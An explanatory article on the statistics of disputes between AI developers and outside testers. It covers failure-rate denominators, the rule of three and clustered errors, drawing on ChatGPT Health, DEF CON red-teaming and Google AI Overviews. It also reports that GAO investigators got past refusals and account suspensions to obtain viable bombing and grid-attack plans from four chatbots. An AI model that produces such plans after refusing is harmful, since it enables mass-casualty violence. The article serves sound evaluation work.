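# Adversarial statistics in disputes between AI developers and external auditors

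## What is in dispute when an outsider reports an AI flaw?

AI developers and outside testers often publish very different failure rates for what sounds like the same behaviour. A *developer* makes or offers an AI system and answers complaints about it. An *outside tester* is anyone independent of the developer who tests the system and reports a problem, such as an auditor, academic, journalist, campaign group or public body. Adversarial statistics are figures that one party to a dispute produces or selects with the other in mind. These figures can be accurate, and the parties mostly disagree about which of several accurate rates should be called *the* failure rate.

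A typical dispute arose in early 2026 over ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that advises the public on medical questions, which launched that January. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 short patient cases in 16 variants each, for a total of 960 responses. In 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%) to cases that physicians had graded as clear emergencies, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when it should have sent the patient to an emergency department. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported much the same objection.

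The objection is about what the 64 responses represent, not the count of 33 errors. The responses came from only four written cases covering two conditions (an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the same researchers counted no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues published both results, so any reader can calculate the pooled rate, but someone who reads only a headline will see one number.

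### What each side wants and what each side can see

A developer usually gains from a low number, which reassures customers and regulators. An outside tester usually gains from a high one, which is easier to publish and may earn money if the developer pays for reports. These incentives sometimes reverse. A developer announcing a fix looks better if the rate before the fix was high. A tester who needs the developer's permission to examine the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes an implicit pressure on industry-dependent researchers to avoid findings that might end their access.

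The developer also has records of real use that the outsider lacks. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, or billions a week, were about healthcare, a share nobody outside the company could have computed. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the organisation with the fullest record of how often a system had the chance to fail may also have an interest in the result. They still see value in such data, and give the example of the driverless-car company Waymo, whose knowledge of its own mileage allowed a comparison with human drivers' crash rates that nobody could have made from public crash databases. Lin, Guo and colleagues ask for openness about data and definitions, and for independent replication where feasible.

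An outside tester typically has "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Even this access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators tend to get days with a model when they would want weeks, and that they often can't verify the information they receive.

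A dispute over a reported flaw may involve internal settings that the outsider can't see. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference hunted for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, who helped to run the event, discovered while processing the reports that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than they had expected (*To Err is AI*, 2024). When the filter caught a harmful request, it prompted the model again with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have inserted a guaranteed refusal. The participants couldn't see how the filter was set up, and the developer's own panel didn't know at first either.

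Developers can also lack information about what an outsider tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted developers about what they need from a report. The developers wanted to know the model, its version, the tester's location and how the tester reached the model (website, programming interface or another company's product). Most of the forms had a standard field only for the model's name. A developer who can't reproduce a failure may be testing a different product from the one the outsider used.

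The two sides also have no obvious place to compare their findings. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) said that flaws were usually reported either in a discreet email to the developer, after which nobody heard of the report again, or through public shaming on social media. Neither route requires anyone to state the *denominator*, the total by which the number of failures is divided to give a failure rate.

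### Why a flaw differs from a software vulnerability

Security researchers have spent some thirty years working out how to report vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software or hardware that somebody can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. One working exploit is generally enough to prove that a vulnerability exists.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) adapt computer security's reporting procedure to AI, but they argue that security's standard for a flaw does not carry over, because everybody expects AI models to make mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. A user who reports that one junk email got through has told the developer almost nothing, and thousands of missed emails may not add much. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter. So a report about a model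 must usually show a pattern, which takes statistics.

One proposal is that an outsider's report should establish a *flaw*, defined as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the developer's stated intent and scope. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The narrower definition is more useful in disputes about numbers because both sides can check the behaviour against a document, although they may still dispute what that document should count as intended.

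A report of a flaw doesn't always need to show a pattern. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum of failures. At one end are "not-even-once" failures, which a developer would find unacceptable on a single occurrence, and at the other are problems that emerge only from billions of data points. Many cases are hard to place on this spectrum. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing precedents that chatbots had made up. They ask whether these were the expected result of a known failure rate or signs of a deeper problem, which two incidents are too few to settle.

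### "This can happen" and "this happens at rate *p*"

An outside tester may be making either of two claims. An *existence claim* is that the system can produce a certain failure, and one authentic record of the failure proves it. A *rate claim* is that the system produces the failure in some proportion of cases. To support a rate claim, the tester needs a denominator, a way of choosing the cases and a rule for what counts as a failure.

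At DEF CON, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it confused a single failure with a systematic one. Participants filed 200 reports, and many contained only one prompt that produced a kind of failure the panel already knew about. The panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. Its payment rules considerably influenced which kind of evidence people submitted. To keep participants interested, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic demonstration. Participants then found that they could mass-produce $50 jailbreaks (prompts that conceal a harmful purpose to get around the safeguards), and the panel stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. This frustrated one security engineer who had profited from them, but he or she learned to build systematic cases and earned $2,350 in total.

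Both sides can treat the question of whether a flaw occurs as a question of how often it occurs. A tester can publish one alarming transcript and leave readers to assume that it is typical. A developer can reply that such answers are extremely rare, which may well be true but does not refute a claim that they occur.

### The statistical terms

Developers normally state their expectations for a model in a *model card*, a public document that describes what the model is for, how well it performs and where its limits lie. Cattell and colleagues give an example for a malware detector, in which the card says the detector will wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones. These rates are measured on each customer's accumulated data and apply to customers with more than 100 devices. If a customer of that size finds that the detector missed 100 of 1,000 malicious files, the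 result matches the miss rate stated in the card.

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, as in 33 of 64. The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact rate that a tester sets out to estimate, with the prompts, settings, counting rule and population all fixed. An example is "the share of parents' questions about children's paracetamol, each asked once of the free public version at its normal settings, that get an answer a pharmacist would call unsafe". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use an imaginary drug trial to show what happens when two target quantities differ. The trial's researchers compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be useless even with flawless counts and an enormous sample.

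A *confidence interval* is a range of values for a quantity that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice to 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in their test cases. The interval for the difference ran from about −8 to +14 percentage points, so the data neither establish nor rule out a racial bias.

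A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six other models. With the original exam-style prompt the models gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time; with the cases rewritten as a patient might type them, and answered in free prose, 78.7%. The p-value was 0.020, so if the format made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about twice in a hundred tries. (It does not follow that there is a 2% probability that format makes no difference. People misread p-values this way constantly.)

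Both tools deal only with chance. Treating the 64 emergency responses as 64 independent cases gives a 95% interval around 51.6% of about 40% to 63%. But the responses came from four cases with 16 variants each, and an interval calculated that way cannot show how the system would handle a fifth case.

### One chatbot, five numbers

A hypothetical example shows how accurate statistics about the same chatbot can differ. The chatbot receives 100 million messages a day, and 0.5% of them, or 500,000, are questions about medicine doses. Of these questions, 99% are ordinary ("how often can I take this?"), and 0.1% of the ordinary ones get a dangerous answer. The other 1% are leading questions, in which the user has already settled on a bad idea and wants agreement, and 10% of these get a dangerous answer.

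The daily failures are then:

- ordinary questions: 495,000 × 0.001 = 495
- leading questions: 5,000 × 0.10 = 500
- total: 995

From these quantities come five different figures.

| Figure | Calculation | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 ÷ 5,000 | How often does a leading question, asked once, get a dangerous answer? |
| 88% | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | How often does a leading question, asked 20 times, get at least one dangerous answer? |
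| 0.2% | 995 ÷ 500,000 | What share of all dosage questions get a dangerous answer? |
| 0.001% | 995 ÷ 100,000,000 | What share of all messages get a dangerous answer about a dose? |
| About 1,000 a day | 495 + 500 | How many dangerous answers about doses does the chatbot give out? |

The 10% is a *one-try rate*, and the 88% is an *any-of-K rate*, the share of prompts that fail at least once in K tries, where K is 20. If every leading question has a 10% chance of failing on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of no failures in 20 tries is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 88%. This depends on every leading question carrying the same risk. If one in ten always failed and the others never did, both rates would be 10%.

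The largest percentage in the table is nearly 90,000 times the smallest, although all of them describe the same chatbot. An outside tester can measure the first two figures with only a public account. The other three depend on how many people ask each kind of question, which is recorded in the developer's logs. A developer might publish 0.001% and a campaigner might prefer "1,000 a day", but both figures express the same fact. The percentage is the daily count divided by a total made up almost entirely of messages unrelated to medicine.

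The right figure depends on who is asking. An engineer deciding what to repair should look at the 10% figure, because leading questions make up 1% of the dosage traffic but cause half of the failures. A health authority would probably start from the daily count. Someone with an ordinary question about an ordinary prescription needs the 0.1% figure from the set-up, which is not one of the five.

### Selective numbers without bad faith

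Either side could mislead by choosing selectively from that table. Cattell and colleagues foresee outsiders submitting reports that look damning but reveal no flaw, and developers rejecting valid reports on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify. But even a scrupulous tester cannot calculate the 0.2% without access to the logs, and a developer's staff may divide by all messages only because they do so for every other kind of failure they track.

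Ordinary design decisions can change a number just as much. Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked separately at the four emergency cases behind the 51.6%. Across their six models (ChatGPT Health was not among them), the rate of insufficiently urgent advice was 17% with the original prompt, 21% when a patient-style message required a one-letter answer, and 50% when the same message allowed an answer in prose. A reasonable researcher could defend any of these formats. The most natural format had the highest rate, although OpenAI's objection could be read as implying that more natural conversation would produce fewer errors. However, every "error" in the prose format was advice to be seen the same day, and the four-point scale had no option for this between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now".

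## What does one failure prove, and what does a clean test prove?

A single alarming answer proves that a system can fail, but testers often write as though the system usually does. Developers make the opposite mistake when they run a few hundred prompts without a failure and announce that the model is safe. The strength of either result as evidence depends mostly on how rare the failure is and how many separate chances the test gave it to appear.

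### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of getting the result if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way, so it favours neither. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds on the first explanation by ten, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

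*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company, and so has a professional interest in which kinds of test people trust. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and anyone can redo it.

In the central example, an outside tester believes the failure rate is 0.1% and the developer believes it is 0.05%. Suppose they run 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The probability of a clean test, with no failures, is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, if the tester is right and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%, if the developer is right. The likelihood ratio is 59/77, or 0.77. After a clean test, someone who began with no preference between the two would give the tester a 44% chance of being right, down from 50%.

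A single failure is slightly better evidence. The probability of exactly one failure in 520 is 31% at the tester's rate and 20% at the developer's. The ratio is 1.54, which would raise the same undecided person's confidence in the tester's rate from 50% to 61%. Either side could claim its result as vindication, but neither result should change an attentive reader's mind much.

### What a clean test rules out

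A clean test puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails at rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* independent trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical journal article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

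For 520 clean prompts, the ceiling is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. That is nearly six times the rate the tester alleged in the example above, so the clean result did little to refute the allegation. The imaginary chatbot in the previous section gave dangerous answers to 0.2% of dosage questions, about 1,000 a day. A test of 520 dosage questions drawn at random from its traffic would have about a 35% chance of finding no dangerous answers.

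Kaur calls it *false certification* when a system has the failure rate that worries people but the test finds no failures. To keep the probability of this below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts without a failure if the worrying rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, but none has as many as 2,995.

The 5% is the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass the 299-prompt test. It is not the chance that a model that passed has a failure rate that high, which also depends on how often better models pass and how plausible each rate was beforehand. For example, a model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass about 22% of the time. If the two rates were equally plausible beforehand, a model that passes has an 18% chance of being the worse one.

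A developer who wants to claim that a clean result favours the lower rate therefore needs a different sample size. Call the higher rate *p*₁, the lower rate *p*₀ and the likelihood ratio the developer hopes to reach *τ*. Then:

*n* ≥ ln *τ* ÷ ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], or approximately −ln *τ* ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

It takes 138 prompts with no failures to halve the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 915 to divide those odds by a hundred. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the numbers are 1,386 and 9,204. Kaur derives the hundredfold standard from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. It suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than delaying an acceptable one.

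At some point the required test becomes impractical. Kaur's working assumption is that no one can run more than 100,000 prompts. At that limit, even a clean test cannot halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular danger is that rare, since hardly anyone has measured such rates. If one is, the developer needs another kind of evidence.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

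Kaur also calculates that a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test of the same size when the higher of the two rates is below about ln(1/*r*) ÷ [2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher. Above that threshold, the clean test is stronger evidence. With *n* = 520 prompts and *r* at one half, the threshold is 0.133%.

Kaur's formulas give the following likelihood ratios for a test of 520 prompts. Ratios above 1 favour the higher rate, and those below 1 the lower.

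| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the top row, finding one failure counts in the developer's favour. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three times. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, but it favours the lower rate by almost seven to one. A tester who publishes that one transcript without mentioning the other 519 prompts has left out evidence that helps the developer, possibly without realising it.

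The bottom row should worry developers more. A clean test there has a ratio of 0.97, so it provides almost no evidence. A single failure doesn't provide much either, because its ratio can't exceed 2 when one rate is double the other.

A reproducible failure is much stronger evidence on the separate question of whether the system can produce such an output. If the tester's method would give a false alarm only one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 100 on that question. When a failure is rare, a clean test is hardly any evidence on that question. Kaur warns against comparing the strong ratio for "can it happen?" with the weak ratio for "how often does it happen?", which can make one failure look eighteen times as informative as a clean test. In the 0.1% example, the failure's true advantage is a factor of 1.7, measured on a logarithmic scale.

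All these figures depend on which two rates the parties compare, and either party can choose them. For the single failure in 520 prompts, with 0.1% as the alarming rate, the likelihood ratio is 1.54 if the acceptable rate is 0.05%. If the tester argues that nothing above 0.01% is acceptable, the ratio rises to about 6.3 on the same data. This is a reason to fix the rates before the test, and Kaur recommends pre-registration.

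### Why 500 paraphrases are not 500 trials

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one prompt doesn't help predict the result of the next. Real test sets seldom meet this assumption. They often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that mishandles one variation of a question will probably mishandle the others.

Suppose a tester writes ten questions and paraphrases each 50 times, for 500 prompts in total. The model fails every version of one question and passes every version of the other nine. The failure rate is 50 in 500, or 10%. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 1.3 percentage points if the tester treats the prompts as independent. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the tester would report a rate between 7% and 13%.

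But the tester has evidence on only ten questions, and the model failed one of them. The usual remedy is *clustered standard errors*, which Miller (2024), who works at the AI developer Anthropic, brought from the social sciences into language model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The method starts with the ordinary formula and adds a term for every pair of answers from the same group. The term is positive when both answers lie on the same side of the average, so groups whose members agree increase the standard error.

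In the example, each of the 50 failures is 0.9 above the average of 0.1, so their group's total is 45. Each of the other nine groups has a total of −5. The squares of these ten totals add up to 2,250. Dividing the square root of that, about 47, by 500 gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, seven times the naive figure. Subtracting two standard errors from 10% gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible and a sign that ten groups are too few for the approximation. An exact calculation for one failing group in ten gives an interval from 0.3% to 45%.

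The same mistake makes a developer's clean test look stronger than it is. With no failures in 500 prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. But if the prompts are paraphrases of ten questions, and paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten trials and the exact bound is 26%. The developer also can't use a clean test to estimate how closely results agree across paraphrases, because every result is the same, and Miller's formula would give a standard error of zero. The developer has to estimate that agreement from another test in which the model did fail.

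Agreement is usually less than perfect. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 500 paraphrases to the equivalent of about 85 independent prompts, and the ceiling after a clean test would be roughly 3.5%. (Only roughly, as Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into these formulas is a rule of thumb.)

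Miller reports the size of the correction for Anthropic's models on several tests. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Testers can't guess the factor from a test's format alone, so they need to calculate it. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), does this calculation for language model tests.

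A tester could fairly reply that the test was meant to cover only those ten questions. If the goal is to estimate the failure rate over their possible wordings, having only ten questions is not a flaw. It becomes one when the tester applies the result to other questions.

Published figures often omit what a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not say how many responses were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%, but Kaur could not calculate one for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate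 with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with any measure of how much the results depended on one another.

Independence is also a problem when testers adapt as they go. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answer, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would mean starting over, ideally with a different tester.

### Four covert tests by a US watchdog

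The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, published a prominent existence claim on November 18, 2026. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators posing as ordinary users tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators still obtained the information every time. They then checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans viable. The plans did contain errors, and one put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

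This is good evidence that each of the four could be misused in this way at the time. Most people would worry about a workable plan for a mass killing without knowing the failure rate, so for a harm this serious, Congress may only need to know that the misuse is possible.

GAO's tests cannot establish a success rate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO ran the experiment once on each platform. By Kaur's way of counting, that is one trial per chatbot, regardless of the number of prompts. One success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%.

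Nobody can use the tests to rank the chatbots, either. GAO didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and all four produced one, so the main result doesn't distinguish them. Any difference in detail between a bombing plan and a grid plan could come from the scenario rather than the chatbot. A ranking would also take far more data. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% failure rate needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each model.

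How much a success proves also depends on how often the same methods would succeed against a chatbot with acceptable safeguards. If they work 90% of the time on a badly protected system and 85% of the time on a well protected one (Kaur's illustrative figures), a success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 between the two. The real situation may be similar. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), published before the tests, stated that "no current generative AI systems are immune to such misuse".

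The companies mostly disputed what the tests meant rather than the basic finding. Mascaro reported that Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about the reason for a request can obtain harmful material, and that it told GAO it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. GAO redacted the details in public but gave its findings to companies that asked, according to ABC News. Google replied that the tests used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. SpaceXAI also objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which it described as lower-risk and subject to different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

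Raw Story, relaying a report by MS NOW, mentions another objection, that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. This doesn't weaken the claim that the chatbots produced the plans. But GAO also wrote that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots added speed, doing in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. To test that, GAO would have had to time similar people working without a chatbot. GAO also concluded that misuse is a "growing" risk, which may well be right, but its tests all took place in a single spring, so they can't show whether the risk is growing.

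Press reports differed in how they described the safeguards. Raw Story's headline said guardrails "fail", and the summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) said they "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing their plans. ABC News wrote "despite safeguards". CBS News' headline, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, continued "when asked to", which leaves out the initial refusals. "Failed to prevent" is accurate for all four tests. "Guardrails fail" is also true of those tests, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about what guardrails generally do, which GAO did not measure.

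## How does the choice of prompts change the result?

A failure rate is an average over the prompts the tester chose. If a model fails more often on some kinds of prompt than on others, a tester can raise or lower the rate without changing the model, by changing the mix of prompts. Anyone who knows the mix of prompts in real use can correct for this, but usually only the developer knows it.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

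The *prompt distribution* is the mix of inputs from which a tester draws the test prompts, with the weight each kind receives. Let *w*₁ be the share of prompts that belong to the first type and *r*₁ the failure rate on that type, and so on for the others. The overall failure rate is then:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

For the imaginary chatbot, whose dosage questions are 99% ordinary and 1% leading, this is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.2%. A stress test with equal numbers of each would give 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 5%, which is 25 times as high.

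*Reweighting* converts the failure rate on a stress test into an estimate for real traffic. The tester multiplies the failure rate for each type of prompt by that type's share of real traffic, then adds the results. Suppose leading questions make up 1% of traffic, and the model fails on 10% of them and on 0.1% of ordinary questions, so the true overall rate is about 0.2%. A tester asks 500 questions of each type and gets 50 failures on the leading ones and none on the ordinary ones (a test this size would find none about 61% of the time). The test average is 5%, but the reweighted estimate is 0.1%, half the true rate, because the test missed the rare failures on ordinary questions. By the rule of three, ordinary questions could still have a failure rate of 0.6%, which would make the overall rate about 0.7%. A reweighted estimate can therefore depend mostly on the easy, common prompts, which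 stress tests tend to neglect.

Reweighting works only if the model fails as often on the test prompts of each type as it does on real prompts of that type. A professional tester may write much more cunning leading questions than a worried parent would, and the traffic shares can't correct for that. They also can't correct for a type of prompt that the tester left out.

A developer's average is just as hard to break down by type of question. If the developer published only the 0.2% average failure rate, even a reader who knew that 1% of the questions were leading could work out only that the chatbot failed on somewhere between zero and 20% of them.

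The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured rate at which Google shows AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days that spring. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, or 13.7% overall, which implies that only about 8% of the searches were questions. If half had been, the overall figure would have been about 37%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an Overview 96.4% of the time for more than 3,600 health questions, and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports 97.0% for 499 English queries. All these figures could be correct, but each depends on the searches tested, so none is the general rate at which Google shows Overviews.

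### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times commissioned Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. The Times published the results in 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. It judged 85% of the answers correct in the first round and 91% in the second. But the share of correct answers that their linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

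Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that the questions were not what people search for and that the benchmark contained errors. In a statement to Ortiz, reported in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, it also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

The first objection is correct about the questions. They came from SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. One question asks for the exact date on which a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. Google's researchers later counted 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The set is clearly not a sample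 of Google searches, and Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid".

Overviews may be no more accurate on real searches than on SimpleQA. OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that models working from memory got wrong, but an Overview can look things up. An obscure date with a Wikipedia page may be easier for a search engine than a long question about symptoms. Agnoli and colleagues took their health questions from another OpenAI benchmark, which came with physicians' scoring guides. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to watch for, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it. That figure isn't comparable with Oumi's 9% error rate, because the physicians had picked out likely mistakes in advance, but it gives no reason to think that SimpleQA is unusually hard for Google.

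The results on sources point the same way. About 11% of the claims in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied lacked support in the cited pages, against 33% in Oumi's SimpleQA test and an estimated 43% of cited statements in Agnoli and colleagues' study. SimpleQA again falls between the other two, but the three teams used different graders and different rules for what to count, so the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap.

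Oumi wrote that Google would have preferred SimpleQA Verified, a set that Google's own researchers made by cleaning up OpenAI's. Using it would have dealt with some of the errors but not with the complaint that the questions don't reflect what people search for. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes cutting the set to 1,000 questions, partly by discarding ones that every leading model had answered correctly. The researchers also meant it for models working without search. Starting from real questions doesn't ensure that a benchmark reflects what people search for, either. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark whose makers started with questions users frequently ask and kept only those that five models had all got wrong.

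Google had made a similar objection before. In July 2025, according to PPC Land, it dismissed a Pew Research Center study of how Overviews affect clicks as "not representative of Search traffic". Pew had used 68,879 searches by people who had agreed to share their browsing. Such people are probably unusual, and Google may have been right both times, but outsiders can't check without data on the mix of real searches, which Google has.

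Errors in the benchmark, the second objection, could account for at most a third of the failures. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were flawed, for example by being ambiguous or having a second correct answer. If Google's Overviews answered all of these well and the grader marked every answer wrong, the true error rate in February would be 6% instead of 9%. If the Overviews repeated the benchmark's mistakes and got credit for them, it would be 12%.

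Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two sets, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score (which accounts for both correct answers and questions the model declined) was 55.1% on the original set and 55.6% on the cleaned one, but these are close partly because changes made during the cleaning cancelled out. Haas and colleagues published the score after each cleaning step. Resolving conflicting sources and allowing sensible ranges for numerical answers raised it from 54.0% to 58.4%, and keeping only the hardest 1,000 questions brought it back down.

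The objection to AI grading applies more to the figure for sources than to the figure for accuracy. Comparing a short answer with a known one is fairly easy, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with their automatic grader on only two of the 300 answers they checked by hand. Deciding whether a web page supports a sentence is harder. Agnoli and colleagues tested an earlier, public version of Oumi's grader on 100 statements. Its verdicts differed from people's on 19 of them, and 16 of those 19 verdicts were too harsh on Google.

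Another weakness of Oumi's method is that it analysed only Overviews whose citations all led to specific passages Oumi could find. If a search showed no Overview, the software tried again several times. The 91% is therefore a share of the Overviews Oumi could assess, and Oumi doesn't say how many there were. Readers could easily mistake the 4,326 searches for the denominator.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* pointed out that the test did not compare Overviews with the ordinary search results people would otherwise have read, which also contain mistakes.

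### From a benchmark to errors per hour

The Times applied the 9% error rate to Google's more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that Overviews provide tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is correct, since five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But the conclusion assumes that every search shows an Overview and that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

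The first assumption is false. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two outside estimates from July of the share of searches with AI Overviews, 43% by Similarweb and 48% by Semrush. If the 9% held, these estimates would cut the total to between 22 and 25 million an hour. Xu and colleagues' 13.7% would cut it to 7 million, although trending searches are not a fair sample of all searches either.

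The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. If 43% of searches show an Overview, an error rate of 1% would mean about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour, and 20% would mean 49 million. The total would be below a million an hour only if the error rate were under 0.4%. "Millions an hour" is therefore a reasonable guess, and "tens of millions" is possible, but Oumi's test can't establish it.

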